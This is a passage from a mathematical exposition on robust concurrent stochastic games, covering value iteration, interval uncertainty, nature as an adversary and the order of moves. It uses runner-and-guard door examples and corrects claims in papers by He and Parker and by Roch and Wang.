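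In the stage game of the slippery version, running pays 0 against one of the opponent's actions and (1 + v)/3 against the other, while hiding pays 1 and v. When v is at least 1/2, hiding is at least as good as running against either action, so the stage game is worth v. Every number from 1/2 to 1 therefore solves Shapley's equation. The lower estimates rise to the smallest solution, which is the true value, but the upper estimates stay at 1. Discounted games don't have this problem because their equation has only one solution.

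The upper estimates may fail to converge because of end components, sets of states in which the two players could keep play forever if they cooperated. Grobelna and colleagues prove that they do converge if there are no end components except among states where the outcome is already settled. Their algorithm adds a step that lowers the upper estimate inside an end component to what player 1 can get by leaving it. In a turn-based game, one can check which single actions lead out, but in a concurrent game, leaving may require a mixed strategy, and there may be no best one.

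Two earlier published rules failed on this kind of difficulty. One sometimes gave upper bounds below the true value, and the other, in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), does not converge when there are end components. The 2025 rule is the first sound one, so when the program stops, the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make hard games any faster to solve. Hide-or-Run still needs about a million rounds for an error of one in a million, and the worst case is still doubly exponential.

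### Irrational values and complexity

Reachability games can have irrational values too. Raghavan's discounted game becomes an example if we divide its rewards by 8 and treat them as probabilities of reaching the target:

- If both players choose their first action, player 1 reaches the target with probability 3/8, the round repeats with probability 1/2, and player 1 loses otherwise.
- If both choose their second action, the target has probability 1/8 and the round again repeats with probability 1/2.
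- If they choose differently, player 1 loses.

The value is (√13 − 2)/12, or about 0.134. Complexity theorists therefore usually ask whether the value is at least some given number p.

| | MDP | Turn-based game | Concurrent game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy for reaching the target | Pure | Pure | May not exist |
| Value, if the data are rational | Rational | Rational | Can be irrational |
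| Is the value at least p? | Polynomial time | NP ∩ co-NP | PSPACE |

For turn-based games, Condon's 1992 result means that a short certificate exists for either answer, yes or no. The certificate can be an optimal pure strategy for one player, because fixing that strategy leaves an MDP that is easy to solve. In a concurrent game, such a strategy may not exist, and a near-optimal one may be too long to write out.

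The known method for concurrent games instead expresses the question as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities and asks whether it has a solution in the real numbers. This takes polynomial space but is too slow in practice. Approximating the value is somewhat easier in theory. Grobelna and colleagues give an algorithm that guesses near-optimal strategies in floating-point form, though they don't consider it practical either. Floating-point form keeps even doubly exponentially small numbers short because only the exponent has to be stored.

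### What this means for robust games

These difficulties carry over to games with uncertain probabilities, because an ordinary concurrent game is a robust game whose uncertainty set contains a single model. Lemma 1 in He and Parker's paper on interval games states that, for objectives without a time limit, each player has a memoryless robust optimal strategy, one that depends only on the current state and guarantees the robust value. Hide-or-Run fits their definition of an interval game even though all its transitions are certain, since their own benchmarks leave transitions of probability 0 or 1 exact. The hider has no optimal strategy in this game, so the lemma cannot be literally true.

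The hider can still lack an optimal strategy when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Suppose that a hider who runs while the thrower waits gets home with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 and otherwise stays behind the hill. The hider can still guarantee getting home with probability 1 − e for every e > 0, but not with probability 1.

The proof wrongly assumes that some strategy achieves the highest payoff, and then shows that this strategy's choices need not depend on the history. In Hide-or-Run, the payoffs have only a least upper bound, which no strategy reaches. For the player who wants to reach the target, the lemma should say that for every ε > 0 there is a memoryless strategy within ε of the robust value. The rest of the lemma still holds for reachability. The player who wants to avoid the target has an exact optimal strategy, and nature, which sides with that player, can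 choose its probabilities without randomising. With a time limit, both players have exact optimal strategies. For example, when t rounds remain in Hide-or-Run, the hider should run with probability 1/(t + 1).

The correction matters more for strategies than for values. He and Parker's robust Bellman equation uses suprema and infima, which exist whether or not any strategy attains them, so the robust value is still well defined. But they take their strategies from the last round of value iteration, so how close those strategies come to optimal depends on the stopping rule. The intervals also can't change which states have value 1, because de Alfaro and colleagues' result depends only on which transitions are possible, and He and Parker require a possible transition to remain possible in every model.

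He and Parker use Hide-or-Run again in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), which presents an algorithm that can certify that no equilibrium exists. They list the game as having no Nash equilibrium. This contradicts the literal reading of their lemma, because a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game is a pair of optimal strategies. Their learner returned a strategy that hides with probability 0.999, which is also what value iteration gives if it stops at a tolerance of one in a million.

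When the players are not enemies and each wants to reach certain final states, no algorithm can always decide whether a concurrent game has an exact equilibrium. Bouyer, Markey and Stan prove this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*.

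## Zero-sum games in which nature sides with the opponent

In the runner and guard game, a runner who takes the left door while the guard watches the right one gets through with probability 0.9. Suppose this number is an estimate for a door that sometimes jams, and that the data support anything between 0.6 and 0.95. The other three probabilities are exact:

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
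|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 | between 0.6 and 0.95 |
| Runner goes right | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The runner knows neither the guard's choice nor the true condition of the door. He and Parker define the value of such a game by putting nature on the guard's side. Player 1 maximises the payoff, while player 2 and nature both minimise it. The robust value of a state s is

V(s) = sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of inf over P of E[X]

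where σ₁ and σ₂ are the players' strategies, P ranges over the transition functions in the uncertainty set, and E[X] is player 1's expected payoff when play starts in s. "Sup" and "inf" work like a maximum and a minimum, but they also cover games such as Hide-or-Run, in which no strategy attains the best number. For the value to exist, the result must also stay the same if player 2 commits to a strategy before player 1 does.

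We treat nature as the guard's ally, even though a jammed door has no goals, because this gives the runner a guarantee. Whichever model in the set is true and whatever the guard does, the runner can get at least V(s) or come arbitrarily close to it.

### The robust recursion

In a game with many states, the definition ranges over all strategies and all models at once, which are too many to search directly. We can instead consider one step at a time, as in Shapley's equation.

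Suppose that in state s player 1 chooses action a₁ with probability x(a₁) and player 2 chooses a₂ with probability y(a₂). The players choose independently, so the joint action (a₁, a₂) occurs with probability x(a₁) · y(a₂), and player 1 expects

Σ x(a₁) y(a₂) · [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · V(s′) ]

where the outer sum runs over joint actions and the inner sum over next states. We can use V(s′) for everything that happens later because the uncertainty set is rectangular, so nature's choice in s does not restrict its choices in other states. Nature now looks for the P that makes the whole expression smallest:

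1. The rewards and the players' probabilities do not depend on P, so nature can only affect the inner sums.
2. The weights x(a₁) · y(a₂) are never negative, so lowering an inner sum never raises the total.
3. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature can lower the inner sum for one joint action without changing the others. It therefore does best by minimising each of them separately.

This gives the robust recursion:

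V(s) = val [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + min over p in U(s, a₁, a₂) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ]

This equation combines the "val" of Shapley's equation with the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation. Given the values of the next states, every entry in the brackets is a number, so the stage game is an ordinary matrix game between the two players. Nature's choice in each cell does not depend on the mixtures x and y, though it could if the cells were linked.

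### The runner, the guard and the doubtful door

Only one cell of the runner's table is uncertain, and nature sets it to 0.6. If the runner goes left with probability p, the chance of getting through is 0.6 − 0.4p when the guard watches left and 0.1 + 0.5p when the guard watches right. These are equal at p = 5/9, so the robust value is 17/45, or about 0.378, down from 0.433 when the runner trusted the estimate. It does not depend on the upper end of the interval, 0.95.

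The old mixture, which goes left with probability 5/12, is a poor choice here. It still gives the runner 0.433 against a guard who watches left, but only 0.1 + 0.5 · 5/12, or about 0.308, if the guard watches right and the door is at its worst. The new mixture does worse than the old one if the estimate of 0.9 was right, because a guard who watches left then holds the runner to 0.378 instead of 0.433.

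The left door has become worse, yet the runner uses it more often, 5/9 of the time instead of 5/12. An agent planning alone would use it less. Suppose a machine replaces the guard and watches the left door with a fixed probability of 2/3, the guard's best mixture under the estimate. With the estimate of 0.9, both doors are worth 0.433 to the runner. In the worst case, the left door is worth only 2/3 · 0.2 + 1/3 · 0.6 = 0.333, while the right door is still worth 0.433. The runner should then abandon the left door, just as the delivery robot avoided the route with the wider range.

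A real guard would respond to this by watching the right door, and the runner would get through with probability 0.1. The guard's response also explains why the runner's mixture moves the other way. The guard now loses less by leaving the left door unwatched, and so watches the right door more often, 4/9 of the time instead of 1/3. That makes the right door more dangerous and leaves the left one unwatched more often. The runner has to go left often enough that the guard gains nothing by watching the right door even more.

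The effect grows as the lower bound falls:

| Lower bound of the uncertain entry | Runner goes left | Guard watches left | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.433 |
| 0.6 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.314 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 or less | 0.2 |

In the last row, the left door may be as bad for the runner when it is unwatched as when it is watched. The guard therefore has little reason to leave the right door, so the runner takes the left door every time.

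Uncertainty can also push the runner away from the doubtful door. Suppose the 0.9 is exact, but the chance of slipping past a guard who watches left is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3 instead of exactly 0.2. Nature picks 0.05, and the runner goes left with probability 0.37, slightly less than before. Watching the left door has become more effective, so the guard would do it more often if the runner did not adjust. The robust value is 0.396.

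### Nature as part of player 2's team

A robust MDP becomes a turn-based game if nature moves at extra states. He and Parker extend this construction to concurrent games and call the result the adversarial expansion. It works as follows:

- For every state s and joint action a, the expansion has an added state (s, a).
- When the players choose a in s, play moves to (s, a) with certainty.
- In (s, a), player 1 has only an idle action. Player 2, who now acts for nature as well, picks a distribution from U(s, a), and chance draws the next state from it.
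- Nobody receives a reward in the added states.

One step of the original game takes two steps in the expansion. Player 2 and nature have the same objective, so player 2 can make nature's choices and no third player is needed. In the runner and guard game, the starting state leads to four added states. Player 2 has nothing to decide in three of them. In the fourth, which follows "runner left, guard right", player 2 sets the runner's chance of success.

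Player 2 needs only finitely many actions in the expansion, even though an interval contains infinitely many probabilities. The average worth of the next state is linear in the probabilities, so it takes its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed distributions. The corners for the doubtful door are 0.6 and 0.95. The expansion is therefore an ordinary CSG with finitely many states and actions, and a 1998 theorem of Martin implies that it has a value. The proof by He and Parker matches every strategy in the interval game with one in the expansion that has the same payoff, which shows that the robust value exists and equals the value of the expansion.

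The expansion gives player 1 some information that a real runner would lack. A player in an ordinary CSG observes past actions, so player 1 could see which distribution nature picked. This does not change the value, because player 1 has near-optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

### The order of moves

In the expansion, nature moves after it has seen the joint action, an order He and Parker call "player-first". In the "nature-first" order, nature fixes all the transition probabilities before play begins, and the players then play an ordinary game knowing those probabilities. He and Parker prove in their Theorem 1 that both orders give the game the same value. Player 1 therefore gains nothing from learning the probabilities before play, whereas the runner does gain from seeing the guard's choice first.

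To prove the result for a single stage game, let A be any payoff matrix that nature can produce, and let A* be the matrix in which each entry is the smallest that nature can produce.

1. Nature can produce A*, because it chooses each entry separately.
2. Take any mixtures x and y. The payoff under A is at least the payoff under A*, since both are averages with the same weights and no entry of A is smaller. If nature moves last, it therefore picks A* whatever the players do, and the game is worth val(A*).
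3. If nature moves first and announces A, player 1 can still use its optimal mixture for A*. By step 2, this guarantees at least val(A*), so val(A) ≥ val(A*). In other words, the value of a matrix game never rises when an entry falls.
4. Nature therefore does best to announce A*, and the game is again worth val(A*).

The same argument covers every order in between, such as nature moving after player 1 but before player 2. For the doubtful door, a runner who hears the announcement "0.6" plays the same 5/9 mixture as one who hears nothing. The order of moves matters to the guard because, unlike nature, the guard has no single choice that is best against everything the runner might do.

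With many states, nature has to announce a distribution for every state and joint action at the start. Suppose it announces the distributions that attain the minima in the robust recursion, and call this model P*. Suppose also that the objective is to reach a target, and let V denote the robust values. In any model, every entry of every stage game is at least as high as in the robust recursion, so value iteration from zero gives estimates at least as high in every round. No model therefore has a value below V. V also solves Shapley's equation for P*, and the value of a reachability game is the smallest solution of its equation, so the value of P* is at most V. The value of P* is therefore exactly V, and nature loses nothing by committing in advance.

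The proof by He and Parker uses the expansion, where player 2 and nature form a team that chooses a strategy σ₂ and a model P. Because the expansion has a value, the team can announce σ₂ and P before player 1 chooses without doing worse. Once P is fixed, the game is an ordinary one that also has a value, so player 2 can go back to choosing after player 1.

The theorem implies that the robust value is the ordinary value of the worst single model in the set. It also reduces computation, because a program has to find nature's choice only once per joint action in each round, not separately for every pair of strategies.

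### Computing the robust value

He and Parker's algorithm never builds the expansion. It starts with a value of 1 at the targets and 0 everywhere else, and repeats the following steps for each remaining state:

1. For each joint action, find the worst distribution over next states, given the current estimates.
2. Build the matrix of the resulting worst-case averages, with any rewards added.
3. Solve the linear program for this matrix, and take its value as the new estimate.

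The first step is the greedy filling used for interval MDPs, which He and Parker adapt from Suilen and colleagues and apply to joint actions. Suppose a joint action can lead to three states worth 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Worth of next state | Interval | Lower bound | Added | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

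The lower bounds leave 0.4 of the probability unassigned, and nature assigns it to the worst states first. The expected value is then 0.5 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.4, which becomes the matrix entry. Nature could lower this value only by moving probability from a better state to a worse one, but it can't, because the state worth 0 is already at its upper bound and the state worth 1 is at its lower bound.

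Solving the usual linear program for the worst-case matrix gives the runner the 5/9 mixture and the value of 17/45.

In longer games, the losses accumulate from step to step. Take the version in which a runner who fails at the right door can turn back and try once more, and let the left door be doubtful on both attempts. The second attempt is worth 17/45, so the worst-case matrix for the first attempt is:

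| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Runner goes right | 0.751 | 0.44 |

The two-attempt game has a value of 0.51, compared with 0.608 when the runner trusted the estimate. Uncertainty about the door lowers the runner's value by about 0.06 with one attempt and about 0.10 with two. On the first attempt, the runner goes left with probability 0.44 instead of 0.29.

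He and Parker find the same pattern in an example with two robots on a grid. They let each uncertain probability vary by 0.01 in either direction and compute the probability that one robot can guarantee of reaching its goal in time without a collision. With this uncertainty, the guarantee falls from 0.81 to 0.77 on a grid of size 4 with a limit of 4 steps, from 0.66 to 0.58 with size 8 and 8 steps, and from 0.52 to 0.42 with size 12 and 12 steps.

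When there is no time limit, He and Parker's stopping rule does not bound the error, as they acknowledge. The sound stopping rule of Grobelna and colleagues should also work here, because the expansion is an ordinary CSG.

Some objectives add up the rewards collected on the way to a target and count the total as infinite if play never reaches it. In a loop without rewards, estimates that start at zero stay at zero, although staying in the loop forever is worth an infinite amount to player 1. To avoid this, He and Parker first replace every zero reward with a small positive one, so that rewards accumulate in loops, and compute the values of this modified game, which are too high. They then run the recursion again with the true rewards, starting from these values.

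### A guarantee for one side only

The robust value protects only player 1, because player 2's strategy may rely on nature's help. In the runner and guard game, the guard's optimal mixture against the worst-case matrix watches left with probability 5/9. If the door actually works 90% of the time, a runner who always goes left gets through with probability 5/9 · 0.2 + 4/9 · 0.9, or about 0.511, far above the robust value of 0.378.

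He and Parker's definition of an optimal strategy for player 2 doesn't account for this. Read literally, it requires the strategy to hold player 1 to the robust value under every model in the set. No guard can do that here, because the game is worth 0.44 when the uncertain entry is 0.95. The definition makes sense if player 2 only has to hold player 1 to the robust value when nature also plays against player 1. This correction also affects their claim that optimal play is an equilibrium under every model.

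A guard who wants a guarantee should solve the game with nature on the runner's side. The filling then runs from the best state to the worst, which raises the expected value in the three-successor example from 0.4 to 0.7. For the doubtful door, nature picks 0.95, the guard watches left with probability 0.68, and the runner gets through with probability at most 0.44. Together, the two calculations show that the true value of the game lies between 0.378 and 0.44. He and Parker suggest using such pairs as confidence intervals.

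It is easy to put nature on the wrong side when the player of interest is minimising. In one of He and Parker's experiments, a robot tries to minimise the total it accumulates before reaching its goal. On the smallest grid, the total is 4.55 with exact probabilities and 4.39 with intervals. If nature had worked against the robot, the total could not have fallen, because nature could still have chosen the exact probabilities. So nature was helping the robot, and 4.39 is a guarantee for the robot's opponent, who wants a high total.

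### Why all models must allow the same transitions

He and Parker require the lower and upper bounds on each transition's probability to be both zero or both positive. All models in the set then have the same possible transitions and differ only in their probabilities.

A game without a guard shows what can go wrong if nature can set a transition's probability to 0. A runner can push against a stuck door as often as it likes, and each push opens the door with probability b. If b lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the runner eventually gets through with probability 1 in every model. If b lies between 0 and 0.1, nature picks 0 and the runner never gets through. The value is therefore 1 for every positive lower bound and 0 when the bound is zero. Programs for these games also begin by finding the states from which play can never reach the target, using only which transitions are possible. That calculation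 would be unreliable if nature could delete transitions.

The probability b needs a positive lower bound to guarantee that the runner eventually gets through. If b could take any positive value up to 0.1, a fixed b would still let the runner through eventually, but nature could use 0.1 on the first attempt and halve the probability each time. The runner's total chance of success would then be at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2.

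The problem does not arise with a time limit or discounting. For example, a runner with ten attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − b)¹⁰, which falls smoothly to zero as b does. The greedy filling also works when some lower bounds are zero. He and Parker describe the condition as essential for tractable robust dynamic programming, but the recursion requires it only when play can go on forever.

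In their paper on learning, He and Parker note that the condition excludes rare or unseen transitions, which can matter when data are sparse. For example, if a door has never jammed in fifty trials, the planner must decide whether jamming is possible before choosing an interval, and the trials cannot settle this.

Similar conditions appear for games with long-run average payoffs. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) credits Solan with proving that the values of a sequence of games converge to the value of the limiting game if the transition probabilities converge and impossible transitions stay impossible. In Solan's result, the near-optimal strategies can differ from game to game, and Neyman lists as an open problem whether one strategy can be near-optimal in all games close enough to a given one. When the objective is to reach a target, player 1 has such a strategy.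 As the intervals around a model shrink, the value of the worst model approaches the value of the original, so a near-optimal robust strategy is near-optimal in all nearby games.

### Time limits and changing odds

Without a time limit, nature can use the same distribution every time the players choose a given joint action in a given state. With a time limit, its best choice may depend on how many steps remain, because this affects what the next states are worth. The program then works backwards from the last step and, for each number of remaining steps, stores a separate distribution for nature and a mixture for each player.

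He and Parker illustrate this with a game in which player 1 has two steps to reach a target. One action reaches it with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves play where it is or sends it to a dead end. With one step left, player 1 fails in either of those cases, so nature can assign probability 0.4 to staying and 0.1 to the dead end. With two steps left, staying gives player 1 another try, so nature does better by assigning 0.2 to staying and 0.3 to the dead end. This lowers player 1's chance of reaching the target from 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.7 to 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.6.

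The example shows that a choice that is optimal on the last step can be wrong earlier. But it does not show that nature has to change its choice, as He and Parker conclude, because 0.2 and 0.3 are optimal on the last step too. A game in which nature does have to change needs next states whose order of worth depends on the time left. Suppose nature divides the probability between two states, and each must get between 0.3 and 0.7:

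- From state A, play reaches the target on the next step with probability 0.5 and is otherwise lost.
- From state B, play certainly reaches the target, but takes two steps.

If one step remains after the move, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0, so nature gives B the larger share and the chance of success is 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15. If two steps remain, A is still worth 0.5 but B is worth 1, so nature gives A the larger share and the chance is 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.65.

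Suppose a fair coin decides whether play arrives at this point early, with two steps remaining after the move, or late, with one. If nature can choose a different distribution for each arrival time, it can limit the chance of success to 0.4, the average of 0.65 and 0.15. If nature must use the same distribution in both cases and gives A probability c, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5c after an early arrival and 0.5c after a late one, so the average is 0.5 for every c.

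The robust value with a time limit is therefore 0.4 in this game. If the true odds are unknown but never change, the guarantee still holds but is lower than it needs to be, since the chance of success is then 0.5.

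## What nature knows when it chooses

In an interval game, nature picks the odds of each joint action's outcomes separately. He and Parker's theorem shows that it then makes no difference whether nature moves before or after the players. The order can matter when one unknown cause, such as a slippery floor, affects several actions at once. Nature then has to set the odds for all these actions together, possibly without knowing which one a player will take. So a player may need to randomise against nature for the same reason as against the guard.

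### A runner without a guard

Suppose there is no guard, but one of the two doors is open and the other is locked. The runner does not know which, so there are two possible models:

| | Only the left door is open | Only the right door is open |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Runner goes right | 0 | 1 |

A runner who always takes the same door has no guaranteed chance of getting through, because that door is locked in one of the models. A runner who goes left with probability x gets through with probability x in the first model and 1 − x in the second. The guaranteed chance is the smaller of these two probabilities, and its maximum is 1/2, at x = 1/2. Grand-Clément (2026) uses an equivalent pair of models throughout *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*.

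This uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular, since opening one door means locking the other. If nature could choose separately for each door, it could lock both, and no strategy could guarantee more than 0.

Nature gains the same power if the link stays in place but nature sees the runner's door before choosing a model, because it then locks whichever door the runner took. Grand-Clément proves that nature is always exactly as strong when it observes both the state and the action before choosing as when it can choose separately for every state and action.

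The original runner and guard game fits this pattern too. Suppose a machine watches either the left or the right door, and the runner doesn't know which. The two columns of the original table are now two possible models of a single-agent problem. The runner's best mixture and guarantee stay the same. If nature could choose a model separately for each door the runner might take, the guarantee would fall to 0.2, as in the game where the guard sees the runner's door first.

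### When a lone agent should randomise

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) established the general result for one agent. If the uncertainty set is s-rectangular and convex, the agent has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state, but this strategy may have to randomise. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) The robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over x of min over P in U(s) of Σ x(a) · [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

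where x is the agent's mixture over actions, and each P in U(s) specifies the next-state distributions for all actions in s together. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst P does not depend on x, which is why the delivery robot needed only a pure choice. With linked odds it does, so the agent can gain by mixing. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that Wiesemann and colleagues also give an example in which every optimal strategy randomises.

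The equation has a solution in which the order of moves does not matter, again because of the minimax theorem. In a single state, with the values of later states fixed, the expression is linear in x and linear in P. Over the whole problem it is not linear in either, because the same probabilities apply whenever play returns to a state. Rectangularity lets us apply the theorem one state at a time.

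Convexity matters if nature moves first. With only the two models above, nature's announced choice would reveal the open door, and the runner would always get through. The convex set adds every model in which the left door opens with probability c and the right door with probability 1 − c. Nature can then announce c = 1/2, and the runner gets through with probability 1/2 whatever it does. Without hearing nature's choice, the runner can guarantee 1/2 with either set, because the worst c for any mixture is 0 or 1.

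Grand-Clément also bounds how many actions the agent needs to mix. If the possible odds in a state form a set of dimension d, d + 1 actions are enough. For example, if the odds of twenty actions all depend linearly on one unknown number, the agent needs at most two of them. If exactly one of ten doors is open, the set has dimension nine, and the runner needs all ten doors to guarantee 1/10.

Linked odds require more computation because, at each state, the agent must solve a joint problem over its mixture and nature's reply instead of comparing one worst case per action. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) credits Wiesemann and colleagues with a form of value iteration that does this in polynomial time. The exact mixture can involve irrational probabilities. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount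 factor of 1/2, the agent should choose the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.732.

### An opponent who cannot coordinate with nature

With a real opponent, there are two minimisers, player 2 and nature. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which they do worse because neither knows what the other is about to do.

Players 1 and 2 each choose action 1 or action 2, once. Play then moves to a good state, where player 1 receives 1 at every later step, or to a bad state, where it receives 0 forever. Player 1's long-run average reward is therefore the probability of reaching the good state. If the players choose differently, they reach the bad state. If they choose the same action, the probability depends on the model, where e is a number between 0 and 1:

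| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose action 1 | 1 | e |
| Both choose action 2 | e | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose action 1. If nature picks the model that is worse for player 1, the payoff is

U(p, q) = min( pq + e(1 − p)(1 − q), epq + (1 − p)(1 − q) )

Suppose player 1 commits to p first. If player 2 replies with action 2 and nature uses the first model, player 1 gets e(1 − p). If player 2 replies with action 1 and nature uses the second model, player 1 gets ep. No mixed reply is better for player 2, so player 1 guarantees the smaller of the two. This guarantee is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals e/2.

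Now suppose player 2 commits to q first, player 1 replies, and nature then picks the worse model for that pair of mixtures. Player 1 has three replies worth considering. Always choosing action 2 gives e(1 − q), and always choosing action 1 gives eq. The reply p = 1 − q makes the two models equally bad and gives (1 + e)q(1 − q). Player 2 wants the largest of these to be as small as possible. The best it can do is q = e/(1 + e), which holds player 1 to e/(1 + e). For e = 1/2, the results are:

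| Player 2's probability of action 1 | What player 1 can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 |

So player 1 can guarantee only 0.25, while player 2 can hold player 1 only to 0.333. In an ordinary zero-sum game, the two numbers would be equal.

The minimax theorem fails here because U is not convex in q. With p = 1/2 and e = 1/2, player 1 gets 0.25 if player 2 always chooses either action, but 0.375 if player 2 tosses a coin between them. Mixing gives player 1 more than the average of the two payoffs because the worst model for player 1 depends on player 2's action, and nature has to pick one model for both actions. Whichever it picks will be the wrong model for half of player 2's choices. If player 2 doesn't mix, though, player 1 can match its action and get 0.5.

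The two numbers become equal again if player 2 and nature share a coin that player 1 cannot see. On heads, player 2 chooses action 1 and nature uses the second model, and on tails, player 2 chooses action 2 and nature uses the first. Each of player 1's actions then succeeds with probability e/2. The coin would not help if player 1 could also see it, because player 1 could match player 2's action. Separate coins for player 2 and nature would not help either, because player 1 has a reply worth at least e/(1 + e) against any pair of independent mixtures.

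For the same reason, making the set convex does not close the gap here, although it did for the lone runner. An even mixture of the two models gives player 1 a probability of 0.75 whenever the actions match. The game is then worth 0.375, which is worse for the two minimisers than the value of 1/3 under either original model.

The gap disappears if nature can choose separately for each joint action. Nature then sets the probability to e whenever the actions match, player 2 mixes evenly, and player 1 gets e/2 regardless of who commits first. Nature no longer needs to guess player 2's action, because it can make the choice that is worst for player 1 in each case. This is why He and Parker could merge player 2 and nature into a single player in interval games.

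When the odds are linked, player 1 can still compute its one-step guarantee with the linear program for an ordinary matrix game, using one constraint for each pair of a player 2 action and a model. In this example, the solution is p = 1/2, with value e/2. But the program treats player 2 and nature as a team that coordinates perfectly, so player 2 can no longer hold player 1 to that value by committing to a mixture.

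### Whose worst case?

Roch and Wang use this game to prove that a robust zero-sum game with long-run average rewards can lack an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state. The arithmetic is right, but the game does not satisfy two of the paper's definitions.

The paper assumes (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty, which removes the gap. The example's two models violate this assumption because the odds after both players choose action 1 determine the odds after both choose action 2.

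The payoffs do not match either. The proof gives player 1 the payoff U and player 2 the payoff −U, which makes nature player 2's ally. But the paper defines each player's payoff as that player's own worst case, and it stresses that the two worst cases in a zero-sum game are generally not opposites. For player 2, the bad model is the one in which player 1 succeeds more often. Player 2's payoff should therefore be −W, where

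W(p, q) = max( pq + e(1 − p)(1 − q), epq + (1 − p)(1 − q) )

With these payoffs, the one-step game has an equilibrium even if the two models stay linked. A game with continuous payoffs has an equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in its own mixture. Here, U is concave in p because it is the minimum of two linear functions of p, and −W is concave in q for the same reason. In equilibrium, both players mix evenly. For e = 1/2, player 1's worst case is then 0.375, and it falls to 0.25 if player 1 switches to either pure action. Player 2 concedes at most 0.375, which rises to 0.5 if player 2 switches to a pure action.

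Roch and Wang attribute the difficulty to average rewards and to nature's ability to change where play ends up in the long run. The example depends on neither, since all the decisions happen in the first step. A one-step game of reaching a target would have the same payoffs. Some other robust game with average rewards may well lack an equilibrium under the paper's definitions, but this example does not show that. The paper's existence theorems use each player's own worst case and do not rely on the example.

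### Fixed odds and changing odds

In the examples so far, nature has chosen only once. When a situation repeats, we also have to decide whether nature must keep its choice or may change it.

Suppose the runner without a guard makes one attempt on each of ten days, and the same door is open every day. A runner who mixes evenly each day gets through five times on average. A runner who remembers past results can try a random door on the first day, learn which one is open, and use it on the other nine days. This gives 9.5 successes on average in both models. If nature can instead switch the locks every night, the runner can't learn from one day which door will be open the next, and no strategy guarantees more than five successes on average.

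Convexity removes this difference. Suppose the left door is open each morning with an unknown but fixed probability c, and otherwise the right door is open. Nature can set c = 1/2, which makes the runner's memory useless and returns the guarantee to five. This is why the result for one agent requires a convex set when the odds are fixed. Grand-Clément shows that the problem is simpler when nature may change its choice at every step. If nature chooses after seeing the state, the agent has an optimal strategy that depends only on the state, whether or not the set is convex.

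Even with a convex set, the difference remains if the uncertainty links several states. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and gives the agent no real choice. The agent receives 1 whenever play stays in the same state and 0 when it moves. One model always sends play to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and nature may also average the two. If nature must use the same average at every step, play stays where it is at least half the time after the first step. If nature may alternate between the two models, play moves at every step and the agent receives nothing.

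When nature can change its choice, its power depends on what it sees first. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows this well if we retell it with doors. The runner starts at the two doors half the time and in a corridor half the time. In the first model, the left door is open and the corridor is a dead end. In the second, the right door is open and the corridor leads to the doors, where the runner arrives one step later. Getting through then counts for half as much, because the discount factor is 1/2. Nature picks one of the two models at each step:

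| Nature picks the model | Runner's guarantee | Runner's best strategy at the doors |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the runner's position and door | 0 | Any |
| After seeing only the position | 1/4 | Go left with probability 1/2 |
| Before seeing the position | 5/16 | Go left with probability 5/8 on the first step and 1/2 on the second |

If nature can see the starting position, it always uses the first model when the runner is in the corridor, so only a runner who starts at the doors has a chance. If it cannot, it has to compromise, because the first model blocks the corridor but leaves the left door open for a runner who starts at the doors, while the second gives a runner in the corridor an attempt on the next step. The runner therefore favours the left door on the first step. By the second step, nature knows that anyone still in play is at the doors, so the runner mixes evenly. A runner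 who uses the same mixture on both steps can guarantee only 3/10.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The agent may also lack information. In a partially observable MDP, it receives only signals about the current state, so it may need to randomise even if nature can choose separately for every state and action. For example, suppose nature first chooses the probability that each of the two doors is the open one, and the runner arrives without seeing which is open. Only one transition is uncertain, so nature has no separate choices to link, but the runner must still pick each door with probability 1/2 to guarantee a 1/2 chance of picking the open one.

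He and Parker note that the order of moves can change the value in robust versions of these models. For example, suppose nature picks the probability p that a coin lands heads, and the coin is tossed twice where the agent cannot see it. The agent bets either that at least one toss will be tails, which wins with probability 1 − p², or that at least one will be heads, which wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

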